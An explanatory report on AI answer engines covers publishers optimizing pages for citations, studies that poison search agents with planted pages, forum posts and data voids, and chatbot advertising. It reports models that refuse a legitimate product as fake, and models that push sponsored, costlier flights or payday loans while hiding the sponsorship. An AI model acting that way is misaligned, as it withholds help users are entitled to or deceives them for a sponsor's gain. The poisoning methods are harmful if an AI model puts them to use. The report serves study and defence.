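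Gao and colleagues ran two controls. In one, which covered retail and debate, nobody rewrote any documents, so their similarity to one another inevitably stayed the same. That result gives no information about the correlation with quality. The other control, which used the randomly chosen features described earlier, is more useful, at least for retail, where its correlation began at 0.096, close to the 0.110 of the main runs. It is less convincing for debate because its correlation there began at only 0.009.

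The values for single domains are also noisy. In news, the correlation was 0.191 after round 15, above its starting value, and then fell to 0.060 by round 20. In debate, a variant of the simulation that changed only how it selected documents for rewriting started with a correlation of 0.050 instead of 0.104, before any documents had been rewritten. The agreement among the six domains is stronger evidence than the size of the fall in any one of them.

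The publishers in this model do not plan ahead or anticipate their rivals, and the ranker never changes. Real publishers could exploit a ranker more skillfully, as the trained agents in the earlier ranking contests did by learning how rivals respond. But a real engine could change its ranker once the winning features stopped indicating quality.

### Whether the editing ever stops

In *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model to study whether publishers would ever stop editing their pages. The model represents each page as a point in a space where nearby points have similar content. A publisher's payoff is its share of the citations minus a penalty that grows with the page's distance from the original version. Publishers take turns making any edit that raises their payoff.

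The answer is also a point in this space, a blend of the pages nearest to the question and the model's own knowledge. When a publisher edits its page, it also moves the answer that every publisher is trying to get close to, whereas the query in a ranked list stays fixed.

What happens next depends on how the engine divides citations. Suppose one page is at a distance of 0.1 from the answer and four others are at 0.3. Under a winner-takes-all rule, the nearest page gets all the credit. Under the linear rule in Dekel's simulations, each page starts with 20% and gains or loses a fifth of the difference between its rivals' average distance and its own. The nearest page therefore gets 24%. The softmax rule, which uses exponential weights, gives it about 23%.

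Winner-takes-all can leave publishers with no equilibrium. The linear rule guarantees that the editing stops if the engine uses every publisher's page. Dekel and colleagues prove this using a quantity that rises by exactly the publisher's gain whenever a publisher makes a profitable edit. The quantity has an upper limit, so edits that each bring more than some minimum gain cannot continue forever. The guarantee no longer holds when the engine uses only the few pages nearest to the question, as engines that search the web usually do. Softmax has no such guarantee, but in simulations with five publishers the editing always stopped when the engine used all five pages.

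Stability did not generally make readers better off. Dekel and colleagues measure user welfare by how close the answer is to the question and how close the cited pages are to the answer. Winner-takes-all almost never settled, yet it usually scored higher on both than the two gentler rules, probably because a prize of 100% gives publishers much more reason to move toward the answer than a prize of 24%. The drawback for publishers was that they moved far from their original pages. The exception was when the model contributed no knowledge of its own and the engine used all the pages, in which case answers were less relevant under winner-takes-all.

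The model treats closeness as relevance and does not account for whether a page is true. In the model, readers benefit as much from a false page as from a true one in the same position, so the model cannot be used to determine whether competition makes answers more accurate.

### What publishers and readers gain

The evidence is strongest for redistribution. For *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) published web pages for 80 fictional brands. Each brand had six products with identical specifications and prices within 0.2% of a common base. One product kept its original description and reviews, and each of the other five had them rewritten with a different GEO method. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok then read and ranked the six pages.

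Pages rewritten with CORE, a method that repeatedly revises text in response to rankings, ranked first for 66% to 76% of brands, compared with 17% expected by chance. A buyer would have received essentially the same product whichever page ranked first. However, Claude Sonnet 5.5, working from the text alone, ranked CORE's version last on average. CORE had also been refined using ChatGPT's rankings before the test. The researchers gave the chatbots the page addresses, so the test did not cover retrieval.

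It is much less certain whether citations bring publishers more visitors. Martinez describes a website whose visits from ChatGPT rose 5.7-fold after its owner optimized some pages, but visits to the untouched pages also rose 3.5-fold. A statistical comparison estimated that optimization increased visits 1.82-fold beyond the general growth, but a check using a false start date did not rule out chance.

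The evidence for a weaker signal comes mainly from CHASE, where the correlation between winning features and quality was low even before the rewriting began. *Predicting What Answer Engines Cite* (2026) cites a study of ten current engines in which page content scores calculated without reference to the question predicted citations only weakly. If that finding holds, publishers have little to gain by copying a general profile of winning pages, and the profile will lose less of its correlation with quality if few of them copy it.

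Whether rewriting makes content worse depends on the kind of edit. In Kong's experiment, an automated checker flagged all 80 descriptions with added statistics because they contained numbers that the specifications contradicted or did not support. It flagged six of the 320 descriptions from the other four methods. In CHASE, where the instructions prohibited inventing content, an audit found fabricated content in 3.4% of rewrites.

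The targeted repairs could make pages more useful, because many of them add information the question calls for. But Tian and colleagues measured faithfulness by how closely the edited text resembled the original, and a page can score well on that measure even if it contains an invented course prerequisite. After the repairs, the answers' scores for clarity and insight changed little, rising by about two points out of 100 with GPT-4.1-mini and falling by two to three with GPT-4.1. Publishers therefore gained many more citations without giving readers a clearly better answer.

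## False claims planted in AI answers, and how answer engines respond

Some publishers go beyond rewriting true pages and post claims they know to be false, hoping an answer engine will repeat them. Search results show the false page beside competing pages, but an answer engine blends its sources into one text, so readers see less of where each claim came from. *GEO-Flag* (2026) warns that readers may also be less willing to check.

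### An invented concept in ten search tools

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (October 2026) reports a field test in which researchers invented ten harmless topics, including products, a place and an abstract concept, and posted articles about them on public sites. They asked ten AI search tools three questions about each topic every day for a week. Of the 2,100 responses, 32.4% cited a planted article and 28.8% repeated a telltale detail from one. Nine of the ten topics got at least one citation, all by the second day. The tenth, an aroma storage box whose name the tools seem to have misread, got none.

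Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, gave a milder summary, reporting that four English-web tools cited the invented concept within a week but that the other topics mostly failed. The two accounts can both be true because the paper counts a topic as a success if even one response from any tool cited it, and two of the three tools that cited the articles most, Doubao and Yuanbao, are Chinese. DeepSeek cited none of the articles.

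False claims about an invented topic are easy to plant because no accurate page competes with them. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* studies this weakness, where someone coins a term and publishes its only definition. Few people would search for such a term on their own, but an advertisement could mention a made-up ingredient and lead readers to ask a chatbot about it.

### From a planted page to a recommendation

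On ordinary questions, a false page competes with true ones, and an engine may retrieve it without repeating its claim as true. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the false claim becomes the agent's own recommendation. The researchers gave 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. The models searched stored Google results, into which the researchers had inserted pages promoting a particular product or service. Each model answered every question once with clean results and six times with different kinds of planted evidence, for a total of 308 cases per model, including 264 attacks.

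Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the planted product. GPT-5.4-mini did so in 0.8% of attacks and Gemini 3 Flash in 31.4%, and the average was 13.4%. The kind of evidence mattered as much as the model:

| Planted evidence | Average of 13 models | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions to the model | 0.3% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Hidden false evidence | 2.4% | 18.2% | 0% | 0% |
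| False search-result summary | 1.2% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| One fake institutional source | 14.2% | 27.3% | 18.2% | 0% |
| Several sources that agree | 24.8% | 72.7% | 27.3% | 2.3% |
| Several sources that cite one another | 37.2% | 65.9% | 29.5% | 2.3% |

Each model's figure for one kind of evidence is based on 44 answers, so a single answer accounts for 2.3%. Still, the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. Chen and colleagues attribute it to what safety training covers. Models have learned to refuse orders they find on web pages, but a page that only presents false evidence doesn't contain any orders.

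Apparent agreement between sources was especially persuasive. Gemini 3 Flash recommended the product in 39% of cases when its results included one planted source made to look independent, 55% with two, and 77% with three. Copies of the same source did not raise the rate, and the position of the pages in the results made no significant difference. People who check several websites before buying follow much the same rule, which works well as long as the websites are independent.

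Some attacks influenced the answer even when the model did not recommend the product. When the planted sources cited one another, 15% of these answers moved noticeably toward the false claim. The figure was under 3% for hidden text and false summaries, so ordinary variation between answers explains only a small part of the 15%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's perfect score came with a drawback on ten questions that Chen and colleagues asked about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real AI agent program. Even with clean search results, Sonnet gave no useful answer to any of them, and in eight cases it rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons as fake or unsafe. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten well, but once the researchers planted pages about an invented add-on, it recommended that add-on all ten times and included the command to install it. Sonnet did not reject the other real products in a small follow-up, so the problem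 may have been specific to OpenClaw.

Chen and colleagues worry that cheaper models will give their users weaker protection. Their results support this among Anthropic's models, where 12.5% of attacks succeeded against the cheaper Haiku. The pattern does not hold across companies, because attacks succeeded far less often against GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, than against Gemini 3.1 Pro (21.2%). These rates apply only when the search engine returns the planted pages, and getting it to return them is often harder than getting the model to repeat their claims.

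### Pages that anyone can edit

One way around that obstacle is to use pages that search engines already favor. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, Cornell Tech, 2026) used 176 questions on 11 topics to test three open-source agents that run many searches and write a long report. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites such as Reddit and YouTube, where anyone can post, and the same few pages appeared repeatedly. One agent retrieved the same product-comparison video for 11 differently worded questions.

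Without changing the real web, Zhang and colleagues then intercepted the search results and gave one frequently retrieved page an extra sentence recommending an invented business or product. The agent Co-STORM received the altered page in 60.6% of runs and repeated the recommendation in 50.6% of those, or 30.7% of all runs. Agents were also more likely to repeat a plausible recommendation. Once they had received the altered page, they mentioned an invented roadside-assistance service in at least two thirds of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency investment in at most 30%.

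The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, and the spread in Chen's results suggests that a stronger model might resist planted claims much better. Commercial products also differ in how often they cite user-generated pages, which made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations and 0.4% of those in OpenAI's equivalent. Still, a forum about medical supplements recognized that it was a target and changed its moderation. In a simulation based on 460 supplement questions, altering one page led the agent to recommend a nonexistent compound 10% of the time.

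### When rivals hold back

Sellers who could plant false claims may hold back if they expect their rivals to retaliate. Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, models this as a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which two sellers choose each period whether to manipulate the ranking. Each refrains until the other attacks, then attacks in every period after that.

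Suppose two sellers share 100 visits per period, an attack costs the equivalent of 5 visits, and it works half the time. A successful lone attacker takes all 100 visits, so attacking first yields an average of 70 after the cost of the attack, instead of 50. If both attack, each averages 37.5, assuming that two successful attacks make the answers so bad that users leave and only 40 visits remain to share. The first attacker therefore gains 20 visits once, then loses 12.5 in every later period, when both attack.

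Whether that is worth it depends on patience, written δ, which is the value today of a visit in the next period. If δ is 0.6, a visit next period counts for 60% of a visit now. Restraint lasts if

δ ≥ (p − 2c) / (p + (1 − β)p²)

where p is the attack's chance of success, c is its cost as a share of the market, and β is the share of the market that survives when both attacks succeed. Here p is 0.5, c is 0.05 and β is 0.4, so the sellers need a δ of at least 0.62. Changing only the chance of success gives a surprising result:

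| Chance that an attack works | Gain from attacking first | Loss in each later period | Patience needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 visits | 7.7 visits | 0.57 |
| 50% | 20 visits | 12.5 visits | 0.62 |
| 90% | 40 visits | 29.3 visits | 0.58 |

Two sellers with a δ of 0.6 don't attack each other when attacks work 90% of the time. If the engine improves its defenses and cuts that rate to 50%, they start attacking, because the mutual attacks that follow do less damage. If the rate falls to 30%, they hold back again.

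This reversal occurs only if sellers have a single strength of attack available. If they can choose a weaker attack at the same cost, the most tempting one in this example works 56% of the time. A defense that caps success at 60% then has no effect, and Hu calls such cases "futile defense regions". Sellers hold back again only once the cap falls to about 38%. Raising the cost of attacking, by contrast, always makes restraint easier.

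Hu takes realistic values from earlier experiments. Attacks through outside web pages worked at most about 25% of the time, and running the attacks in one study cost between $15 and $450. If an attack costs $50 and the market is worth $10,000 per period, sellers need a δ of about 0.83, again with β at 0.4. A period is the time a rival needs to notice and respond. If that is a week, an established company would easily meet the threshold, but someone who expects to abandon an anonymous account by then would not.

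The model also assumes that sellers see each other's attacks, but in practice they see only changes in rankings and citations. Hu concedes that this would make restraint harder. When sellers are unequal, restraint depends on whether the one with the cheapest or most effective attack chooses to hold back. Readers have reason to dislike the arrangement even where it works, because sellers punish an attack by manipulating answers themselves.

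### Warnings, filters and Google's spam policy

Answer engines can also respond themselves by telling the model to examine sources skeptically, which is easy to do and helps somewhat. In Chen's tests, such a prompt cut the success rate of attacks from 17.4% to 6.1% on MiniMax M2.7, but only from 31.4% to 24.6% on Gemini 3 Flash.

Skepticism can also lead a model to ignore good evidence. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) put one manipulative page among nine ordinary ones and counted how often GPT-5.5 used it as a supporting source, a looser standard than recommending a product. A warning reduced this from 45% to 36% of answers, but use of the ordinary pages, compared with an answer written without any manipulation, also fell from 90% to 72%. The paper's defense reduced use of the manipulative page to 5% and kept use of the ordinary pages at 87%.

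Filters that look for odd text do poorly because planted text can look normal. One such filter barely helped GPT-5.5, at 44%. Detecting optimized pages isn't enough either, because an optimized page may be true. *Counter-GEO-Bench* (2026) therefore tests defenses on pairs of rewrites, one that keeps a page's information and one that distorts it.

Google has also responded through its spam policies, which by June 2026 covered attempts to manipulate AI answers in Search, Southern (2026) reported in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*. Southern cited the Cornell Tech study to explain why enforcement at the source is difficult. Google can demote a website that exists only to spam, but a false sentence in a long, mostly honest discussion is much harder to act on, because demoting the page also removes the honest comments. Zhang and colleagues found that dropping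 all user-generated pages stopped their attack but made the reports worse, and that simple anomaly detectors missed both the planted text and its effects.

The sites that host the posts have data that answer engines lack, such as which accounts act together. *GEOHunter* linked 1,985 accounts on three Chinese platforms to one paid-placement network with an estimated 466,357 promotional placements. The network supplied between 4.5% and 20% of the retrievable pages that nine engines cited, depending on how strict the attribution is. No single article would reveal an operation of that size, and the study concludes that defenses need signals from accounts and platforms as well as from the text. Much of the work therefore falls to forum moderators, even though they earn nothing from the AI answers.

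### Rewarding facts as well as penalizing tricks

Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, propose giving publishers an incentive to add substance to their pages. They first simulated five rounds without that incentive, in which a program rewrote shopping pages to win citations and the engine responded by warning its model about suspicious patterns. The rewrites got worse, and by the fifth round a page about a survival game advertised "over 100 unique dinosaurs", a detail absent from the original, and contained four to six unsupported claims.

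A harsher penalty might seem the obvious remedy, but manipulative pages share many features with good ones, such as clear headings and precise details. Xu and colleagues derive the engine's best penalty, α, for the case where penalties are small:

α = max{0, (B − μβ<sub>q</sub>ρσ<sub>q</sub>σ<sub>m</sub>) / (Q + γ)}

B, the benefit of penalizing, is how many citations the rewritten pages lose when the engine first applies a slight penalty. The term after the minus sign is the harm to good pages. It grows with the correlation between quality and manipulative style (ρ), the weight the engine puts on not demoting good pages (μ), how strongly quality drives citations (β<sub>q</sub>), and how widely pages vary in quality (σ<sub>q</sub>) and in manipulation (σ<sub>m</sub>). The denominator reflects how quickly a stronger penalty loses its effect (Q) and the burden of applying it (γ).

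Suppose, with invented numbers, that B is 0.6, the four factors multiply to 1, and the denominator is 2. If style and quality are uncorrelated, the best penalty is 0.6 / 2 = 0.3. If their correlation is 0.3, the best penalty is 0.15. At a correlation of 0.6 or higher, it is zero, so the engine does best not to penalize manipulation.

The proposed mechanism compares each page with its earlier version. A page's suspicion score is the size of the edit multiplied by how closely the page matches known manipulative patterns. The engine then subtracts a credit, up to a cap, for every fact that the old version supports and the new one makes easier to find. Suppose an earphone page scores 0.4, and its rewrite makes the battery life, weight and sweat resistance easier to find. At 0.1 per fact, its score falls to 0.1. A page that added "industry-leading" instead would stay at 0.4. The engine shows its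 model the least suspicious pages first but removes none.

Xu and colleagues tested this defense on three datasets with three answer engines. Their combined score adds two percentages: how much of a rewritten page's visibility the defense removes, and how far the page ends up above or below its original visibility. The defense beat the best of three older defenses in all nine settings, by 2.2 to 24.1 points, with an average of 12.1.

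That score is a poor measure of protection, however, because undoing a rewrite's visibility gain always scores lower than doing nothing. Suppose a rewrite raises a page's visibility from 100 to 120. A defense that returns it to 100 cuts visibility by 16.7% and leaves the page 0% above its original, for a total of 16.7. An engine that does nothing cuts visibility by 0% and leaves the page 20% above its original, for a total of 20.

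The score can therefore be high simply because the rewrites were effective. On shopping pages with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the published percentages imply that rewrites under the new mechanism gained about 19% in visibility before the defense took effect, compared with about 1% under the simple warning. That could be a good result if the rewrites gained visibility by bringing out facts.

The separate quality ratings suggest that they did, modestly. An LLM judge rated the factual accuracy of the rewritten shopping pages at 0.820 out of 1, compared with 0.778 to 0.788 under the older defenses. The page about the survival game was left with one unsupported claim instead of four to six. The answers improved less, with an average rating of 0.520 compared with 0.515 for the best alternative.

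### Pages with no earlier version

All of this depends on the engine having retrieved the page both before and after the edit. Xu and colleagues defend this assumption with studies from 2003 and 2004, in which about 40% of web pages changed within a week and only about 8% were new. Those figures are two decades old, and planted content is more likely than the average page to be new. The articles in the October field test were new, as are those that a placement network posts for its clients.

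Xu and colleagues say that a new page earns no credit and still faces the suspicion penalty. But their published algorithm sets the size of an unobserved edit to zero and multiplies the pattern match by that size, so a new page has a suspicion score of zero however manipulative it looks. In the earphone example, a newly invented page would rank ahead of the honest rewrite, which still has a score of 0.1. The engine could fix this by giving new pages a default penalty, but that would also penalize honest new pages.

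Even a complete history shows only whether a claim is old. If the first version states a false battery life, that claim counts as supported, and the publisher can earn credit for displaying it more prominently. Checking claims against other websites is not a reliable fix, because many fabrications went undetected when Xu and colleagues let the simulated manipulator create a supporting page. They leave the use of trusted outside sources to future work.

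Answer engines also differ in their access to old versions of pages. A search company that crawls the web can keep its own copies, while a chatbot that relies on outside search providers may receive only the current text. For some pages, the earlier version is also the wrong standard. If a manufacturer recalls its earphones, the old text won't mention the recall, so comparing against it would give an honest update no credit for the fact buyers most need.

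## Answer engines that rank and sell placement

The defenses against planted claims assume that the company running the answer engine wants to give people the best answer it can, but a company that takes money from the businesses its engine recommends may have a reason not to.

### Search diversion

*Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?* (Hagiu and Jullien, 2011) analyzes search diversion, in which an intermediary makes people search more than they would like. The intermediary may do this to earn more from each visitor, even if fewer people visit, or to influence the stores it lists, for example the prices they set. In an early version of the paper, *Designing a Two-Sided Platform*, the intermediary is more likely to make search worse when it earns more from shoppers at the lesser-known store than from shoppers at the popular one.

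Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people ask an answer engine for a hotel and all of them would be happiest at hotel A. Hotel A pays the engine $2 per booking and hotel B pays $4. If the engine puts A first, everyone books it and the engine earns $200. If it puts B first, 20 people get annoyed and stop using the engine. Of the 80 who stay, half book B and half keep looking until they find and book A. The engine then earns 40 × $4 + 40 × $2 = $240, which is $40 more than it would earn by putting everyone's preferred hotel first.

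Competition can reverse this. If users can easily switch to a good rival, 40 may leave instead of 20, and the remaining 60 bring in only $180. The engine earns $3 per user when it diverts and $2 when it doesn't, so diversion is no longer more profitable once a third of the users leave. But users have no reason to switch to a rival that diverts just as much.

Charging users for access also weakens a platform's incentive to divert them, as Hagiu and Jullien find in *Strategic Search Diversion, Product Affiliation, and Platform Competition*. If each person in the example also paid the engine a $3 subscription fee, the engine would earn $500 with A first and $480 with B first, because it would lose the fee from everyone who left.

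All of this depends on users noticing that the engine favored B over A. Users who have to scroll past B to find A can tell that the engine wasted their time. But if the engine gives them a single confident recommendation for B, they may never learn that A exists, and hardly anyone will leave.

### Where the ads are

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on February 9, 2026. The test covered logged-in American adults on the Free tier and the low-cost Go tier, while more expensive tiers stayed free of ads, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). These users pay little or nothing, and the theory predicts that the incentive to divert is strongest for them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by October 21 the ads had reached 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them.

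OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and that it labels ads as sponsored and separates them visually from the answer. It also keeps ads away from sensitive topics such as health and politics. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) later introduced a visual ad that can appear while ChatGPT is generating an image.

Google extended advertising to AI Overviews on desktop in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by that December, according to Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*. Anthropic has instead made the absence of ads a selling point, running Super Bowl commercials about keeping them out of conversations with Claude, according to *ChatGPT begins testing ads while keeping answers independent and conversations private*. Perplexity tested ads in 2024 and 2025 and dropped them in February 2026, citing trust, although the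 source for this is an anonymous guide, *Do ads influence ChatGPT's answers?*. If these accounts are right, at least two companies think enough users care about ads to choose a chatbot based on them.

### An auction beneath the reply

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how ChatGPT picks an ad:

1. The system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and looks for ads with similar ones.
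2. A language model reads the chat and nominates candidates.
3. Filters check each candidate's eligibility, relevance and likely engagement, along with the advertiser's budget and targeting rules.
4. An auction sets the placement and the price.
5. A last check can drop an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late.

The ad appears below the reply, with a neutral introduction written by a separate model. In February, OpenAI said only that if several advertisers matched a chat, the most relevant would come first. Advertisers can now also bid through software from Magnite and PubMatic, which OpenAI brought in to fill unused ad space, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*.

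Such an auction can combine money and relevance by using a rule common in search advertising, which ranks each ad by its bid times its expected click rate. Suppose one hotel bids $4 per click and the system expects 2% of people to click, so showing the ad is worth $0.08. Another bids $2 with an expected 5%, which is worth $0.10. The second hotel wins despite its lower bid, and it pays the least that would still have won, $0.08 / 0.05 = $1.60 per click. The rule favors ads people want to click, which don't always serve them well.

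The timing of the auction matters more than its formula. ChatGPT's auction fills a space under an answer that a different system writes. An engine could instead hold the auction before writing the answer and add the winning ad to the passages the LLM reads, so the sponsor would be buying influence over the answer's wording. Researchers have designed auctions that try to preserve the quality of such answers, but *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) points out that these auctions judge quality by how close an answer's meaning is to that of the unsponsored answer, which does not measure how much a person benefits from the answer.

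### Checking OpenAI's promise

Separate systems for ads and answers block the most direct way for advertisers to influence answers, but not slower ways. For example, a company could come to prefer versions of its model that keep people talking about products, because those conversations have more room for ads. OpenAI says it optimizes answers for what is most helpful. In March it reported that ads had no impact on its measures of consumer trust, but those measures cannot rule out steering that people don't notice.

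*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees the ads, which doesn't settle whether the ads change the answers. For *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues collected 1,536 responses to product questions. ChatGPT stated a personal preference in 79% of its responses that recommended products, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. Advertisers have more to gain from influencing recommendations that are presented as personal preferences.

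The same audit suggests why a good test would be hard. The recommended products often changed when the researchers repeated a request, so a change after an ad campaign would be weak evidence that the ads caused it. Researchers also can't rely on running thousands of questions through OpenAI's interface for developers, because on average only 12% of the websites it displayed matched those in the ChatGPT app for the same question. A convincing test would have to repeat the same questions many times in the app, with and without a given advertiser.

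### Models that know who the sponsor is

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the model that writes the answer is told about the sponsor. It gave 23 models the role of a booking assistant whose operator earns commissions from certain airlines. The instructions suggested favoring those airlines but did not require it. Each model then chose between a sponsored flight and a comparable one at about half the price.

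Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Models recommended it to 64% of users whose messages suggested a well-paid job and to 49% of users who seemed poorer. When Wu and colleagues stated the commission and the user's wealth, most models' recommendations depended on how much the extra cost would hurt the user, and less consistently on the size of the commission.

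In another test, the user asked to book a specific airline that was not a sponsor. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight, but when models mentioned the sponsored alternative, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus, one of the models that recommended the sponsored flight least often in the first test, failed to disclose the sponsorship in 98% of such cases.

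The travel blog View from the Wing, in *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, objects that the experiment by Wu and colleagues only shows models following instructions, and that a wealthier traveler might reasonably pay more for a better airline. The first point is right about live chatbots, since the experiment didn't test whether any company gives its model such instructions, though it does show that a company would have to do little to make a model favor sponsors. The second point has some force. The sponsors were picked at random, so a liking for one airline cannot explain the results, but the sponsored flight was always the expensive one. Part of the gap between rich and poor users may therefore reflect a guess that richer users prefer more expensive flights.

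Instructions to protect the user did not work reliably. When Wu and colleagues told GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini to act only in the customer's interest, the two models often recommended the sponsored flight in over 90% of trials. Davood Wadi and Yu Ma's *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* (2026) varies the party for whom a shopping agent acts, according to *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*. A travel site's assistant and a traveler's own agent may see the same two flights but act for different parties.

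Users can protect themselves, at least on price, by first asking for a neutral comparison table. Maier and colleagues repeated the flight test with ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. When the user asked for the table first, the rate of recommending the sponsored flight fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open-weight models and from 53% to zero for the OpenAI models. But few people would think to ask for a table unless they already suspected the advice.

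A table also helps little when every sponsor is harmful. Maier and colleagues told the models to promote payday lenders, which make small loans at very high interest, and then had a user describe money trouble. The two OpenAI models promoted a payday lender or loan in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 96%.

### Persuasion, placement and labels

These tests measure advice, and people can ignore advice. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep. The researchers marked a random fifth of the catalog as sponsored, so a choice at random would land on a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Afterward they asked people which books the system had promoted, and scored anyone who had noticed no bias as zero:

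| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that argued for sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Same, unlabeled and told to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

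Showing sponsored books first made little difference to how often people chose them, but when the chatbot argued for them, people chose them nearly three times as often as in search. This supports OpenAI's decision to keep ads out of the answer, provided they stay separate. Labels seem to offer weak protection once the chatbot itself is selling, because the rate fell only from 61.2% to 55.5% with labels, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

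The harm to these shoppers was probably slight. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the others. When offered a dollar instead of the book, people in every group kept the book at similar rates, from 30% to 39%. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points among people the chatbot had tried to persuade. Real sponsors are not chosen at random, and the same persuasion could lead someone to buy a flight that costs twice as much as the alternative.

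### What advertising can do for users

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) says that ads help keep a free tier available to more than a billion weekly users, and puts ad revenue at a pace of $1 billion a year by the end of August. People on the Free tier can turn ads off if they accept fewer daily messages. A student who can't afford a subscription may well be better off with a labeled ad under each answer than with no chatbot.

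A restaurant's willingness to pay for a labeled ad can also be a sign that its customers come back. Suppose an ad costs $12 for each new customer and a meal brings in $8 of profit. A restaurant whose customers never return loses $4 on each one. If half of the customers return for two more meals, the average customer brings in $16 of profit, and the ad pays for itself. A labeled ad can also bring attention to a new restaurant that no website has reviewed yet.

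A high bid for placement is a poor sign that a product suits the user when the seller's profit comes from high prices instead. A payday lender can afford a high bid because its borrowers pay so much, and at a 10% commission a booking site earns $140 on a $1,400 flight but only $60 on a $600 one. Labeling paid placements at least lets readers know that money was involved, so they can ask why the seller was willing to pay.

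### The UK's fair-ranking rule

On June 17, 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) imposed a ranking requirement on Google's general search service. *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) requires Google to rank organic (unpaid) results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria and to be open about how it does so. The rule covers generative AI features, and a CMA press release specifically names AI Overviews. It does not apply to ChatGPT because the CMA imposed it only on Google.

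Google must also treat its own services the same as competitors' in rankings, according to the CMA's *Fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026). The CMA's *Fair ranking CR notice* gives publishers that Google has manually excluded from its index a way to settle disputes. Google has until December 17, 2026, to comply.

When the CMA brought Google's search under its special regime in October 2025, Google objected that many of the measures being discussed could slow product launches in the UK. The final rule partly addresses this by allowing an exemption of up to six months where Google needs it to test new organic features on live users.

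The CMA's *Fair ranking CR interpretative notes* exclude sponsored content from the rule, including its ranking, its design and the amount of space it takes up on the page. Google could therefore rank every unpaid result fairly and still push all of them further down by selling more ads above them.

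## Selling data and content to AI companies

Publishers that lose visits to AI answers can try charging AI companies for their content. The homework-help company Chegg blamed AI Overviews when its traffic from non-subscribers fell 49% in January 2025 (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026, *Do AI Overviews Benefit Search Engines?*). Some of that drop may have come from students going straight to chatbots.

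AI companies want content for training models and for retrieval. Content owners can charge for each page, license a whole collection or list a dataset on a marketplace.

### A cent per page

Cloudflare, whose network delivers and protects websites, runs a scheme called pay per crawl that charges crawlers, the programs that fetch pages for AI companies. When Cloudflare launched the scheme as a private beta, it explained that a crawler either offers payment with its request and receives the page, or receives a price with the HTTP response code 402, "Payment Required". Cloudflare handles the sale.

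Site owners normally set a flat price per request, but they can also have their own server set prices dynamically. They can choose whether to block each crawler, charge it or admit it free, but all paying crawlers are charged the same price, according to Cloudflare's *Pay Per Crawl FAQ*, updated in August 2026. A site therefore cannot charge more for training than for retrieval.

Cloudflare's instructions for crawlers use an example price of one cent per page fetched. At that price, a company that copies a 10,000-page site once for training pays $100. An answer engine that fetches one popular page 1,000 times pays $10, or one cent if it fetches the page once and keeps a copy.

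Cloudflare (2025) announced that crawlers can look up which sites charge, starting in December 2025. This helps AI companies that are willing to pay find content, but it could also help others avoid paying. If a newspaper charges for a story and another site summarizes it for free, an answer engine may need only the summary. Charging should therefore work best for content that is hard to find elsewhere.

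### Paying before looking

A company that pays to crawl a page must pay before it can judge the page. This hardly matters at a cent a page, because the company can buy a few pages and stop buying if they are poor, but it matters much more for a large dataset. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that buyers cannot value information until they have seen it, and by then they have no need to pay for it.

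Suppose that half the datasets on a marketplace are worth $100 to a buyer and cost $60 to collect, while the other half are worthless and cost nothing. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most $50. Sellers of the valuable datasets then lose $10 on each sale and leave, and only the worthless datasets remain. This is George Akerlof's "market for lemons", named after bad used cars.

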